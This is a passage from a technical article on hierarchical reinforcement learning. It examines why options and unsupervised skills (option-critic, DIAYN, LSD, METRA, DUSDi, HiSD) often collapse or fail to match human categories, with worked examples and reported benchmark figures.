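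*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes both failures and attributes them to incorrect hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training. These settings matter, but the one-way drift in β follows from the definitions of Q and V, so no choice of learning rate removes it.

### Two numbers that reveal a collapse

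A set of four options may contain only one that the agent uses. If option i is active for a share pᵢ of all steps, the effective number of options is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four options with equal shares give N = 4. With shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, the entropy is 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 = 0.168, and N is about 1.2. In practice, this second agent has one option, although it was designed with four.

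N doesn't detect options that stop at every step, because an agent that constantly switches between four options may still use them equally. The mean duration of an option shows this. If an option stops with the same probability β in every state, it lasts 1/β steps on average, which is 20 steps for β = 0.05 and one step for β = 1. A low N with long durations indicates that the agent uses one option most of the time, while a high N with durations near one step indicates constant switching.

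Both numbers can look normal even when the options are copies of one another. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) describes this third kind of collapse. Four identical policies that take turns, each running for 20 steps, score N = 4. Detecting this requires comparing what the options do in the same state. A low N doesn't always indicate collapse, since an option that only helps a robot up after a fall should have a small share.

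### Five repairs

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) penalizes the agent by a deliberation cost η whenever an option stops, on the grounds that choosing takes computation. The termination update therefore uses A + η instead of the advantage A. In the example with Q = 4.9 and V = 5.0, setting η = 0.2 changes −0.1 to +0.1, so the update now lowers β. Continuing is still worth 4.9, but stopping is worth only 5.0 − 0.2 = 4.8.

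On four Atari games, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100 percent without a switching cost, and higher costs brought it down. Adding the cost often improved scores too. In Hero, the agent scored 2,625 without a cost and 20,100 with a cost of 0.02. But when the method also counted future switching costs, a cost of 0.005 produced a score of zero in the same game. The right cost depends on the size of the rewards, so a cost of 0.2 makes no difference where the gap between options is 10 points.

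Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task reward from the termination update, though the option's policy still learns from reward. Their termination critic trains each option to end in a predictable place by minimising the entropy of its final state across all the states in which it starts. An option that is equally likely to end in any of four cells has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, while one that always ends in the same cell has an entropy of zero. They report that terminations concentrate in a few frequently visited states and that lower entropy is associated with better planning.

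This objective comes closest to what an observer needs, because someone who has seen such an option end a few times can predict where it will end next. But it doesn't favour places that people would name, because any single cell minimises the entropy equally well, and the learning process determines which one the option ends in. The objective also assumes that every option eventually stops, and the researchers describe guaranteeing this as an open problem.

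Kamat and Precup gave their agent a bonus that grows as its options' action probabilities diverge in the same state. The agent also learns to end options in states where they differ more than average. Because the options can't differ more than average in every state, this rule doesn't push them all towards stopping at every step. In tests on simulated walking bodies, plain option-critic ended up using only one option, while the new method kept using both. The new method learned more slowly at first because it had two options to train.

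In Chunduru and Precup's *Attention Option-Critic*, each option has a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the agent's observations, so different options respond to different features. Training increases both the expected reward and the distance between masks. In an example from the four rooms, plain option-critic used its four options 88.12, 11.88, 0 and 0 percent of the time, or about 1.4 effective options. With masks, the shares were 19.5, 34.3, 8.1 and 38.1 percent, or about 3.5 effective options. The observation in this grid is only the agent's location, so each mask is also a map of where its option applies.

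Klissarov and Precup addressed the imbalance in training. After each step, their method updates every option in proportion to the probability that the agent would have been running it. Suppose the current option stops with probability 0.2 and the agent then chooses equally among four. The current option gets a weight of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and each of the others gets 0.05 instead of zero. If the current option almost never stops, the other weights fall almost to zero, so the method helps little once one option runs nearly all the time.

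In the four rooms, this method reached option-critic's performance in about half as many episodes. Updating all options at every step also made them more alike there, so the researchers added a setting that controls how often all options are updated. On simulated bodies, options generally lasted longer than with an earlier method, but their durations varied widely between runs, and the researchers report that some runs and learning rates still produced degenerate options.

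### Collapse in recent experiments

The problem persists in experiments by Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026). In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, they trained five variants with four options each in the four rooms for 5,000 episodes, with ten runs per variant. Every variant always reached the goal in testing, but the variants differed greatly in how long their options lasted.

| Variant | Mean option duration (steps) | Mean steps to the goal |
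|---|---|---|
| No deliberation cost | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed cost of 0.005 | 1.73 | 33.0 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Cost that falls as options last longer | 27.28 | 68.7 |
| Opportunity cost | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The agents without a cost ended an option about 17 times per episode but changed to a different one only about seven times, because otherwise they picked the same option again. A picture that colours each step by the active option would therefore make these options look longer than they are. The agents with the longest options changed option about once per episode and took more than twice as many steps to reach the goal, so longer options are not necessarily better.

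The opportunity cost in the last row is a penalty for stopping, equal to the amount by which the running option's value exceeds that of its best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. If the running option is worth 5.0 and its best alternative 4.9, the penalty is 0.1. If the values are reversed, the penalty is zero, so it would not flip the sign in the earlier example. The penalty protects the best option from noise and lets the agent abandon the others. The resulting options still last only three steps on average, and Ammoura and colleagues state that their results provide no evidence of semantic specialisation.

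Option-critic agents typically perform better with more options, but Liu and Jing question whether this shows that the options divide the work. They forced every option to stop after one step, and almost all of the improvement remained in a version of the four rooms with a one-point penalty per move. Ordinary agents needed an expected 962.5 steps with one option and 117.4 with eight. With forced stopping, the figures were 963.2 and 122.5.

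They attribute this to the policies inside the options, which barely explore. With the usual settings, an early estimate that slightly favours one action can push its probability above 99.9 percent, after which the option rarely tries anything else in that state. A typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 60 percent of states, however many options the agent had. But as the number of options grew, the chance that all of them were wrong in the same state fell from 59 to 4 percent. When Liu and Jing had the forced-stopping agents try random actions during training, agents with one option needed only 36.5 steps, while those with eight needed 85.0.

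The extra options served as backups. A map of which option the agent uses in each state could still show distinct regions, and an observer might mistake the borders between them for steps in a plan, when they only mark where one copy of the policy fails and another works. Liu and Jing could check each option state by state only because the grid is small enough to solve exactly, so it is less certain how much this explanation applies to options in video games or robots.

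### One task needs only one option

Training on a single task causes a problem even if options are kept from becoming too short. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, argue that when there is only one task, the best option is the entire solution. Their objective favours options that let an agent earn a high reward with few choices, and an option that solves the whole task needs only one. With one task, this objective reduces to that of Harb and colleagues. A deliberation cost therefore keeps options from shrinking to single steps, but pushes them towards covering the whole solution.

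A household robot that only fetches one cup gains nothing from separating "go to the kitchen" from "pick up the cup". If it must also fetch plates and close the kitchen window, a separate option for going to the kitchen becomes useful. When there are more tasks than options, the agent can't store a complete solution to each one, so it benefits from storing the parts that several solutions share.

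Wan and Sutton tested this in a variant of the four rooms with several tasks. The discovered options seemed to lead to the rooms' entrances and stop there, and planning with them took about as much computation as planning with two human-designed options. This fits the finding that networks favour busy crossings when they learn efficient routes for many different trips. Klissarov and Precup saw something similar in experiments with simulated bodies, where long-lasting options clearly appeared only after the task changed.

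The single-task argument concerns which options an objective favours, but training may stop well before an agent reaches them. The argument is therefore consistent with the results of Bacon and colleagues, whose options tended to end near doorways although the agent had only one goal at the time. Training on a variety of tasks is also not enough to produce options that match the units people use. The tasks must share parts that people also separate, and someone has to choose those tasks.

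### What "interpretable" rests on

Researchers often describe the repaired options as interpretable, usually based on pictures. Bacon and colleagues say their agent's solution to the submarine game Seaquest is easy to interpret. They illustrate it with a bar showing which of two options was active during one stretch of play. One option produced sequences that included the "up" button, and the other produced sequences that included "down". Harb and colleagues coloured an agent's path through the maze game Amidar by option. With a deliberation cost, the path had long stretches of one colour, and options ended at certain intersections, which they describe as key decision points.

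Kamat and Precup interpret their own examples in the same way. In a T-shaped maze, options ended in the corridor, before the agent had chosen a side. In a single room, one option turned to look for the goal and the other walked to it. Klissarov and Precup coloured the path of a simulated four-legged body and described one option as moving forward and the other as going around walls.

These descriptions are plausible, and the pictures show that the agents weren't switching between options at random. But in the main texts of these four papers, the researchers supply the descriptions themselves and report no experiment in which other people named the options or predicted what they would do. A prediction test would be simple to add. The researchers could tell some people that an option means "go up", ask them what the submarine will do when it runs short of oxygen or meets an enemy above it,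 and compare their answers with the guesses of people who had only watched the game. The number of options also matters. The main Atari experiments used eight, but the Seaquest example has two, which Klissarov and Precup say they chose partly to make the results easier to interpret.

The repairs can succeed without making options meaningful to a person. Kamat and Precup's one-legged hopper switches between two options in mid-air, just before it lands, and they say both help it keep its balance. The set isn't degenerate, because the agent uses both options and they do different things, but "balance" describes both equally well and so doesn't tell an observer which one is running. Conversely, a degenerate option may be easy to describe. If a single option controls the agent throughout the four rooms, "go to the goal" may describe it well enough to predict its path from any cell, but a person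 who wanted to correct how the agent crosses one room would have no smaller option to change.

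## Skills that a network can tell apart and a person cannot

Options trained on a task's reward often end up as copies of one another, because the reward doesn't depend on whether they differ. Another family of methods removes the task and rewards the agent for having skills that differ. The best known is DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), by Eysenbach and colleagues. It uses a neural network to determine what counts as different, and a network can easily tell apart skills that look identical to a person.

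### How a discriminator trains skills

DIAYN keeps one code z for a whole episode, and its aim is for the states the agent visits to reveal which code it is running. The mutual information between states and codes measures how well they do:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

H(Z) is the entropy of the code, or an observer's uncertainty about it before looking at the agent. H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the agent's current state. With 50 equally likely codes, H(Z) is ln 50, or about 3.91 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the state always identifies the code, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is about 3.91 nats. If all 50 skills behave alike, the mutual information is zero.

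Eysenbach and colleagues add a term for how randomly each skill acts, so the full objective is

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

A skill that acts randomly but can still be identified must stay far from the states that other skills visit, or its random actions would carry it into them.

Calculating H(Z | S) exactly would require the true probability p(z | s) of each code in every state. The discriminator q(z | s) estimates this probability instead. A wrong estimate can only lower the average value of log q(z | s), so

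I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)],

with equality when the estimate is exact. The expression in brackets becomes the agent's reward in each state:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z).

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the discriminator. Both updates make the codes easier to guess, so the two networks cooperate.

DIAYN also keeps all codes equally likely throughout training. An earlier method learned how often to use each code and soon used only a few. Eysenbach and colleagues tracked this collapse with the effective number of skills. The term −log p(z) is the same for every code, but it keeps the reward from falling below zero as long as the discriminator does better than chance. Without it, the agent would do best by ending each episode as soon as possible.

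### The reward for a centimetre

With 50 codes, the reward is zero when the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 2 percent, which is chance level. It rises to 3.22 at 50 percent, 3.81 at 90 percent and a maximum of 3.91 at 100 percent.

Suppose a robot arm learns 50 skills that include waving, pressing a button and pushing a cup. Another arm learns to hold still at 50 heights, each a centimetre above the last. If the sensors report height to the nearest millimetre, the discriminator can identify the second arm's code from any single state. Once it can do the same for the first arm, both arms receive a reward of 3.91 per step. The randomness term counts against the second arm, which can't act very randomly because it must keep its height to within a centimetre. But Eysenbach and colleagues weighted that term at only 0.1 in their experiments.

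Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, explain why training tends to produce the second arm. Rescaling the states, or transforming them in any other reversible way, leaves mutual information unchanged, so it has infinitely many optimal solutions. Training usually reaches the easiest one to learn, and holding a pose is easier than running. A still body also produces predictable states, which make the code easier to recover.

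The randomness term can produce a division that people would recognise. For small grids, Eysenbach and colleagues work out the best skills mathematically. Each skill wanders within its own region, and the regions have short borders because a skill next to a border must avoid moves that cross it, which makes it less random. The shortest borders are at doorways, so in two connected rooms each skill would take one room. People and bottleneck algorithms divide such places the same way. However, a grid has no joint angles or arm heights, where skills could differ without a person noticing.

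### Running, flipping and holding still

The skills DIAYN originally found on simulated bodies were varied and easy to name. Without any task reward, a two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to flip and to fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, dive and hop in both directions. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills.

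They also found a way to retrieve a skill without knowing its code. Given a recording of the states in an expert's performance, the discriminator estimates which code most probably produced it, and the cheetah then runs that code. This worked for standing upright, flipping and landing on its face, but not for a handstand. The researchers named all these behaviours themselves, but the behaviours differ so obviously that most observers would probably agree with the names.

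Later experiments with the same objective produced much less movement. Park and colleagues measured the average distance between the first and last state of an episode, with all state variables on a common scale. They compared DIAYN with DADS, a related method that rewards skills whose next states are predictable from the code. On the cheetah and the ant, agents using skills from either method ended up closer to where they started than an agent acting at random. The ant mostly took up different postures on the spot.

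These results don't directly contradict the original ones, because Eysenbach and colleagues used numbered codes, while most of Park's comparisons used continuous codes. But a similar problem appeared with numbered codes when a controller had to choose among a cheetah's eight skills to jump over hurdles. The longer DIAYN and DADS had trained, the worse the controller did. Park and colleagues attribute this to the skills becoming more static with training.

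The choice of simulator may matter as much as the objective. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained DIAYN on another widely used version of the hopper, in which an episode doesn't end when the hopper falls over, as it does in the original. They show eight of the 20 learned skills. In all eight, the hopper moved straight into a contorted pose, with none of the hopping that Eysenbach and colleagues had reported.

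Voelcker and colleagues attribute the change to the missing termination rule, and the reward formula supports this. If an episode can last 1,000 steps and a fall ends it at step 100, the hopper loses up to 900 × 3.91, or about 3,500 points of reward. To avoid that loss it has to stay upright, which takes a lot of movement on one leg. When a fall doesn't end the episode, the hopper can lie down and hold a pose without losing this reward. However, the second hopper also has an extra joint, so the DIAYN experiment doesn't isolate the cause. They tested the termination rule on its own only with algorithms that learn from a task reward.

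A person could tell these poses apart and might call them "folded" or "bent backwards". Such skills may pass the recognition test, though few people would choose them as steps in a task. Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) describe a more serious failure in *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on a task reward plus a reward for making its codes recoverable from its movements, but in one example, different codes all produced what looked like the same clockwise turn.

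Xie and colleagues' explanation is that the policy can vary a small detail of the motion with the code. In a hypothetical case, the robot might raise one foot 9 cm for one code and 10 cm for another, which barely affects the motion but is enough for a network to identify the code. They don't report the network's accuracy for the robot that kept turning, so the pictures alone can't rule out the simpler explanation that the policy ignored its code.

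Their remedy is to add random noise to the network's input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, a network choosing between foot heights of 9 and 10 cm is almost never wrong. At 1 cm it is right 69 percent of the time, and at 5 cm only 54 percent. To be right about 98 percent of the time with 5 cm of noise, the two heights would have to differ by 20 cm, which anyone could see. But equal noise on every variable is a crude substitute for human eyesight, because people may notice a small tilt of the head and miss a large change in the force on a joint.

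### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a reward for travelling. In their method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), a network φ assigns each state a point in the same space as the codes. The agent tries to move that point as far as possible in the direction of its code:

maximise E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

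Here s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of the episode. The constraint prevents φ from magnifying small differences. If positions are in metres, raising an arm by a centimetre can move the point by at most 0.01, while walking ten metres can move it by 10. Under DIAYN, both could receive the same reward of 3.91.

With continuous codes, LSD produced ants that moved far from the start in almost every direction. With 16 numbered codes, it produced five skills for moving about, six for rotating, three for posing and two for flipping. These counts rely on the researchers' own sorting, but they show that rewarding distance doesn't have to reduce every skill to walking.

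LSD also gives its continuous codes a meaning that a person can use. To get from state s to a goal g, the agent sets its code to point from φ(s) to φ(g). Park and colleagues tested this with a simple agent moving on a plane. LSD and a version of DIAYN restricted to positions both reached every goal within 10 units of the origin along each axis, the area where the agents had trained. With goals up to 80 units away, LSD still reached 92 percent and the DIAYN version 15 percent. The description "the code is a direction of travel" therefore held far outside the training area, and choosing a code had the effect this description implied. No people took part, but the experiment comes close to the prediction and control tests.

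An observer who knows the ant's code can predict where the ant will go but not its gait. Park and colleagues found that φ has almost no correlation with the angles of the ant's leg joints, because the legs swing back and forth while the body travels. The result also depends on how researchers scale the state variables, since a variable with a larger range offers more distance to travel. The method may fail altogether with camera images, because the pixel difference between two images is a poor measure of how far a robot has moved.

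METRA, a successor to LSD, measures distance in time. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, which builds on METRA, gives its objective as

maximise E[Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s′ is one step from s.

The points for any two states can then be no further apart than the number of steps between them. Two spots on opposite sides of a thin wall may be 20 cm apart but 50 steps away. LSD treats them as close and METRA allows them to be far apart, which better matches how people think about getting to the next room. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists methods that use other distances, based on how hard a change is to control or on differences in language. In each case, a designer chooses which differences matter, and the agent finds behaviours that make them large.

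### Bodies with many joints

A large difference is more likely to look meaningful on a simple body, where there are few ways to travel far. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tried METRA and DIAYN on a simulated human body with 69 controllable joint movements and 359 numbers describing its state. With METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and seemingly at random. DIAYN's skills weren't meaningful either. Episodes ended whenever the body fell, a rule that may have helped the original hopper but wasn't enough here.

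Rho and colleagues also searched the codes for good skills. For each of their recorded human motions, which included walking, running and punching, they tried 500 codes and kept the one whose movements came closest. Neither method produced a close match. Together with the disordered movements, this is good evidence that the methods had not found the most ordinary human categories. Some skills may still have been recognisable, since a body could hop or crawl without matching any of the recordings.

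Their explanation is that the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, but only a small fraction of those movements are meaningful. Skills can therefore be diverse simply because they move the joints differently. Their own method starts from recordings of human motion, so people supply the categories that diversity alone did not produce.

Distance-based rewards have a further problem with repetition. METRA's reward is a sum of small changes in φ, and all the intermediate points cancel:

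(φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) + (φ(s₂) − φ(s₁)) + … + (φ(s_T) − φ(s_{T−1})) = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

Suppose the state describes the body but not its position in the room. After one full stride, a walking body returns to nearly the same pose, so φ(s_T) ≈ φ(s₀) and METRA's total reward for the stride is close to zero, even though "walk" is one of the first names a person would give to a movement. Adding the body's position to the state would reward walking, but only for the distance it covers. Rho and colleagues also report that such added variables come to dominate the codes, and the policy concentrates on them instead of on meaningful behaviour.

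### Many sets of codes score equally well

Even if people could recognise every behaviour, the codes might still not match the distinctions people make. Swapping codes 4 and 7 throughout a trained DIAYN agent leaves its objective unchanged, and 50 skills can be numbered in 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴) equally good ways. This arbitrary numbering does little harm, because someone can watch each skill and name it.

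Mixing causes more trouble when a code has several parts. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an agent learning to control a car's speed, steering and headlights. A smaller version has two speeds, headlights that are on or off, and a code with two digits, a and b.

| Code (a, b) | Separate code | Mixed code |
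|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | slow, lights off | slow, lights off |
| (0, 1) | fast, lights off | fast, lights on |
| (1, 0) | slow, lights on | slow, lights on |
| (1, 1) | fast, lights on | fast, lights off |

Both codes produce the same four behaviours, and in both the car's state identifies the code perfectly, so the mutual information is ln 4, or 1.39. But with the mixed code, changing b to make the car go faster also switches the lights. Someone who relied on the description "b is speed" would predict the speed correctly but not the change in the lights.

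Researchers call this an identifiability problem, because the data and the objective don't determine which of several solutions is the intended one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version in 2019. For any code whose parts are statistically independent, there are infinitely many other codes that thoroughly mix those parts and have exactly the same distribution. No method can distinguish these codes using only unlabelled data unless it makes assumptions about the data or the model.

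A rotation shows how this works for continuous codes. If a and b are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, then so are

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

If a controls speed and b controls steering, changing u alone changes both, yet u and v look statistically just like a and b.

Kim, Park and Kim (2021), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, tried to separate the parts of a code by compressing it. Their method, IBOL, first trains a low-level controller that takes a direction for each state variable, such as "increase this one", and turns it into motor commands. A second stage generates trajectories by giving the controller goals of this kind, and learns codes z from the resulting states:

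maximise I(Z; G | S) − β · I(Z; all states in the trajectory).

The code must help predict the goals G while keeping as little other information as possible. In practice, the term that limits other information draws the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Kim and colleagues argue that this encourages each dimension to carry separate information. In their plots of an ant's paths, similar codes lead to similar paths, and the mapping looks simpler than with DIAYN.

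A simple map is useful for prediction, but it doesn't determine the choice of axes. Hu and colleagues cite Locatello's theorem against IBOL for this reason, and the rotation above leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged. If IBOL's dimensions match the ones people use, something else must produce the match, such as the low-level controller, which already has a separate input for each state variable.

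*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves an identifiability result for contrastive successor features, a method related to DIAYN. The method draws codes uniformly from the surface of a sphere and scores how well a code fits a learned feature by their inner product. If the policies for different codes are also sufficiently diverse, the learned features reflect features of the environment rather than an arbitrary scramble. The analysis also implies that making policies as random as possible is a poor choice for skill learning, although DIAYN's objective rewards randomness.

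This doesn't fix the axes either. Applying the same rotation to all the features and codes leaves every inner product unchanged, and a uniform distribution on a sphere stays uniform. The theorem can support the claim that a system has learned about speed and steering, but not that one number in its code represents speed.

Some sets of skills that tie differ in behaviour as well as in numbering. Eysenbach and colleagues show that two skills in an open square grid can divide it into top and bottom halves just as well as into left and right. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a more telling example, in which an agent can either take an action that reveals an unknown fact about its world or go to one of two places that reveal nothing. In one optimal pair of skills, each skill goes to a different uninformative place. In another,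 one skill always reveals the fact and the other never does. The final state identifies the skill perfectly in both pairs, and DIAYN's objective gives both pairs the same score.

People would distinguish learning a fact from standing in a particular spot, but the objective doesn't favour a set that contains this distinction. Across all the optimal pairs, the agent learns the fact with a probability of at most one half. Viteri and colleagues use this example to study exploration. Their proof covers exact solutions, so it doesn't show which pair a trained network would learn.

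### Giving each part of the code its own job

Hu and colleagues avoid the mixing problem by requiring more information about the environment. Their method, DUSDi, needs a state that someone has already divided into factors, such as speed, steering and lights. It gives each factor Sᵢ its own part of the code Zᵢ and maximises

Σ [ I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ · I(all other factors; Zᵢ) ].

The agent earns reward when a part of the code can be read from its own factor, and loses some when that part can be read from other factors. The researchers set λ, the weight on this penalty, to 0.1 because some factors can't change alone. For example, a robot that must use one object to move another will affect both.

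For the small car, this objective gives the two codes different scores, while DIAYN's objective gives both 1.39. If a is paired with the lights and b with the speed, the separate code scores 0.69 for each pair, or 1.39 in total. In the mixed code, b still determines the speed, so that pair scores 0.69. But the lights depend on whether a and b differ, so the lights alone give no information about a. That pair scores 0, and the total falls to 0.69.

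Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with a version of DIAYN that had the same multi-part codes. They tested both in a simple shooting game, an environment with ten agents that each operated their own station, and iGibson, where a simulated household robot switched appliances on and off with a remote control. They measured disentanglement, which is close to 1 when each part of the code affects one factor and close to 0 when each part affects many, and informativeness, which is how well the code as a whole predicts the factors. The figures are averages over three training runs.

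| Environment | Disentanglement, DUSDi | Disentanglement, DIAYN | Informativeness, DUSDi | Informativeness, DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting game | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Ten agents | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| iGibson | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

The DIAYN codes carried nearly as much information about the state as the DUSDi codes, but almost none of it was separated by factor. A person could learn what a complete DIAYN code does by watching the behavior it produces, but couldn't change one part of the code and expect only one thing to change. The separation in DUSDi also helped controllers that choose among skills. They learned tasks that required doing several things at once much better with DUSDi skills than with DIAYN skills. On a simple walking body, where most tasks only involve moving somewhere, DUSDi performed about as well as earlier methods.

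These scores measure agreement with the list of factors, so they are only as meaningful as the list. If someone described the car by its speed and by whether exactly one of "fast" and "lights on" is true, DUSDi's objective would give the mixed code 1.39 and the separate code 0.69. Nobody would choose such a description by hand, but an algorithm that extracts factors from images might produce a flawed one whose flaw is harder to notice. Hu and colleagues got DUSDi to work from images of the ten agents, using a network trained beforehand to pick out separate objects. This approach suits a scene of distinct moving points better than a kitchen, where a person might count a cup and its contents as one object or two.

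DUSDi also doesn't determine what a skill does within its factor. In these experiments it used DIAYN's form of reward for each part of the code, so a part assigned to the height of a robot's arm could still learn 50 heights a centimetre apart. An engineer would know that this part moves only the arm, but would struggle to see the difference between codes 23 and 24.

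## Steps found in recorded behaviour, and how well they match human labels

Segmentation methods take recordings of an agent that is already doing something useful and cut them into consecutive steps, whereas DIAYN and its successors learn behaviour from scratch. Every moment of a recording can be given two labels, one from the algorithm and one from a reference list. Researchers can then directly measure how well the discovered skills match human categories by counting how often the two labels agree.

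### Cutting a recording by reconstructing it

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) cuts recorded sequences of states and actions into segments by learning to reproduce the actions. It gives each segment a code z, and a policy π(a | s, z) must reproduce the segment's actions from the states and that code. If a segment runs from halfway through chopping wood to halfway through mining stone, a single code has to account for two kinds of behaviour, so the reconstruction is usually better when the cut falls between them.

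Reconstruction doesn't rule out the collapses seen in option-critic, where options shrink to single steps or one option takes over. Kipf and colleagues therefore favour segments close to a chosen length λ, giving a segment of length L a weight proportional to

e^(−λ) · λᴸ / L!

With λ = 5, a segment of five steps has a weight of 0.175, compared with 0.034 for one step and 0.018 for ten. The user also sets the maximum number of segments, and Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the correct number is a weak form of supervision.

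The Ordered Memory Policy Network (OMPN; Lu and colleagues, 2021) also learns by predicting actions, but its memory has several levels. Higher levels change less often, so a change at a high level marks the start of a new step. The design comes from *Ordered Memory* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a network for nested sequences, such as lists of operations inside other lists. The trees recovered from that network's memory agreed with the true nesting. Those problems define the correct tree, whereas a recording of someone making a pickaxe has no markers showing how the steps are nested.

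### From video frames to a grammar

Both methods require a record of the agent's actions. Hierarchical Skill Discovery (HiSD), which Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues present in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), uses only what the agent saw. They tested it on Minecraft and on Craftax, a simpler game seen from above in which the player also gathers materials and crafts tools.

The first step turns each video frame into a list of numbers. For Craftax, a standard statistical method compresses each image to 650 numbers that keep about 99 percent of the variation. For Minecraft, a pretrained network called MineCLIP summarises each frame in 512 numbers.

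HiSD then assigns frames to skills by optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of things at the lowest total cost. Each of K skills has a prototype, a typical frame summary, and C(t, k) measures how much frame t differs from the prototype of skill k. The algorithm looks for the assignment Γ that minimises

Σ C(t, k) · Γ(t, k) + α · R(Γ) + λ · D(Γ),

where Γ(t, k) is the degree to which frame t belongs to skill k. R adds a penalty when frames close together in time go to different skills. D adds one when the overall shares of the skills stray far from a target, usually equal shares. This second penalty is soft, so a skill may be rare, appear several times in an episode or not appear at all. Finally, each frame gets the skill with the highest Γ.

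As a simplified example of what R does, suppose one frame in the middle of a wood-chopping sequence looks slightly more like stone-mining, with a penalty of 0.4 for stone and 0.5 for wood. Based on appearance alone, the frame would be assigned to stone. If each of its two neighbours adds 0.1 to the penalty for a label that differs from theirs, the total for stone is 0.6 and the frame stays with wood.

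The third step discards durations, so WWWWWSSSSS becomes WS, and joins all the episodes into one long string with a marker between them. The Sequitur algorithm then compresses the string into a grammar, a set of rules in which one symbol stands for a sequence of others. Sequitur creates a rule whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, and deletes any rule that it uses only once. No rule can span two episodes.

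Take two episodes in which an agent collects wood (W), builds a table (T), makes a pickaxe (P) and then collects either stone (S) or more wood:

W T P S | W T P W

The pair W T occurs twice, so Sequitur replaces it with A. Now A P occurs twice, so it becomes B. The rule for A now has only one use, inside B, and Sequitur removes it. The result is

B S | B W, with B = W T P.

A person might call B "make a pickaxe". There is some reason to expect such agreement, because the Lightbot players also preferred subroutines they could call more often. Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to the subroutines of a large program, which programmers write so they can recombine them.

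But compression finds a boundary only where the recordings vary. If every episode followed the order W T P S, compression would turn the whole recipe into one rule, with no boundary between making the table and making the pickaxe, although a person would still see two tasks.

### Three ways to score a match

Found skills are just numbers, so scoring begins by pairing each found skill with at most one reference label, choosing the pairs that agree best. Consider an episode of ten frames:

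Truth: WWWWWSSSSS
Found: AAAAAAAABB

The best pairing is A with W and B with S. Frame accuracy is the share of frames whose labels agree under this pairing. The labels agree on the first five frames and the last two, so frame accuracy is 70 percent.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of frames that a skill and its label share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. A and W share five of the eight frames they cover together, so their IoU is 62.5 percent. B and S share two of five, so theirs is 40 percent. The mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over labels, about 51 percent here.

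Segment F1 counts whole segments, and a found segment is correct if it overlaps a true one by more than half. Only A passes, so one of the two found segments is correct and one of the two true segments has a match. Precision and recall are therefore both 50 percent, and so is F1, which combines them.

When one label dominates, frame accuracy is the score that penalises missed labels least. If nine of ten frames show wood-chopping and a method assigns all ten to one skill, its frame accuracy is 90 percent but its mIoU is 45 percent, because the label it missed counts as zero in the average.

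### Craftax and Minecraft

Harvey and colleagues used a planning program to make 500 recordings for each Craftax task, and an OpenAI model that had learned to play from videos to make 500 Minecraft recordings. The Minecraft recordings stop once the agent has two blocks of stone, after about 786 frames on average, and include a lot of wandering. The researchers labelled the Minecraft frames once with 44 fine labels, such as mining an oak log and mining a birch log, and again with 14 broader ones.

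The figures below are mean intersection over union (mIoU) in percent, averaged over five runs and two ways of pairing skills with labels. All three methods were given the number of skills. CompILE and OMPN also received the recorded actions and the true order of the steps. CompILE also received the number of segments, and OMPN received the depth of the hierarchy.

| Task | HiSD | CompILE | OMPN |
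|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, collect wood and stone (2 labels) | 63 | 76 | 75 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order (5 labels) | 66 | 45 | 30 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varying order (5 labels) | 59 | 32 | 27 |
| Craftax, mixed goals (5 labels) | 62 | 56 | 49 |
| Minecraft, broad labels (14) | 38 | 6 | 14 |
| Minecraft, fine labels (44) | 31 | 6 | 14 |

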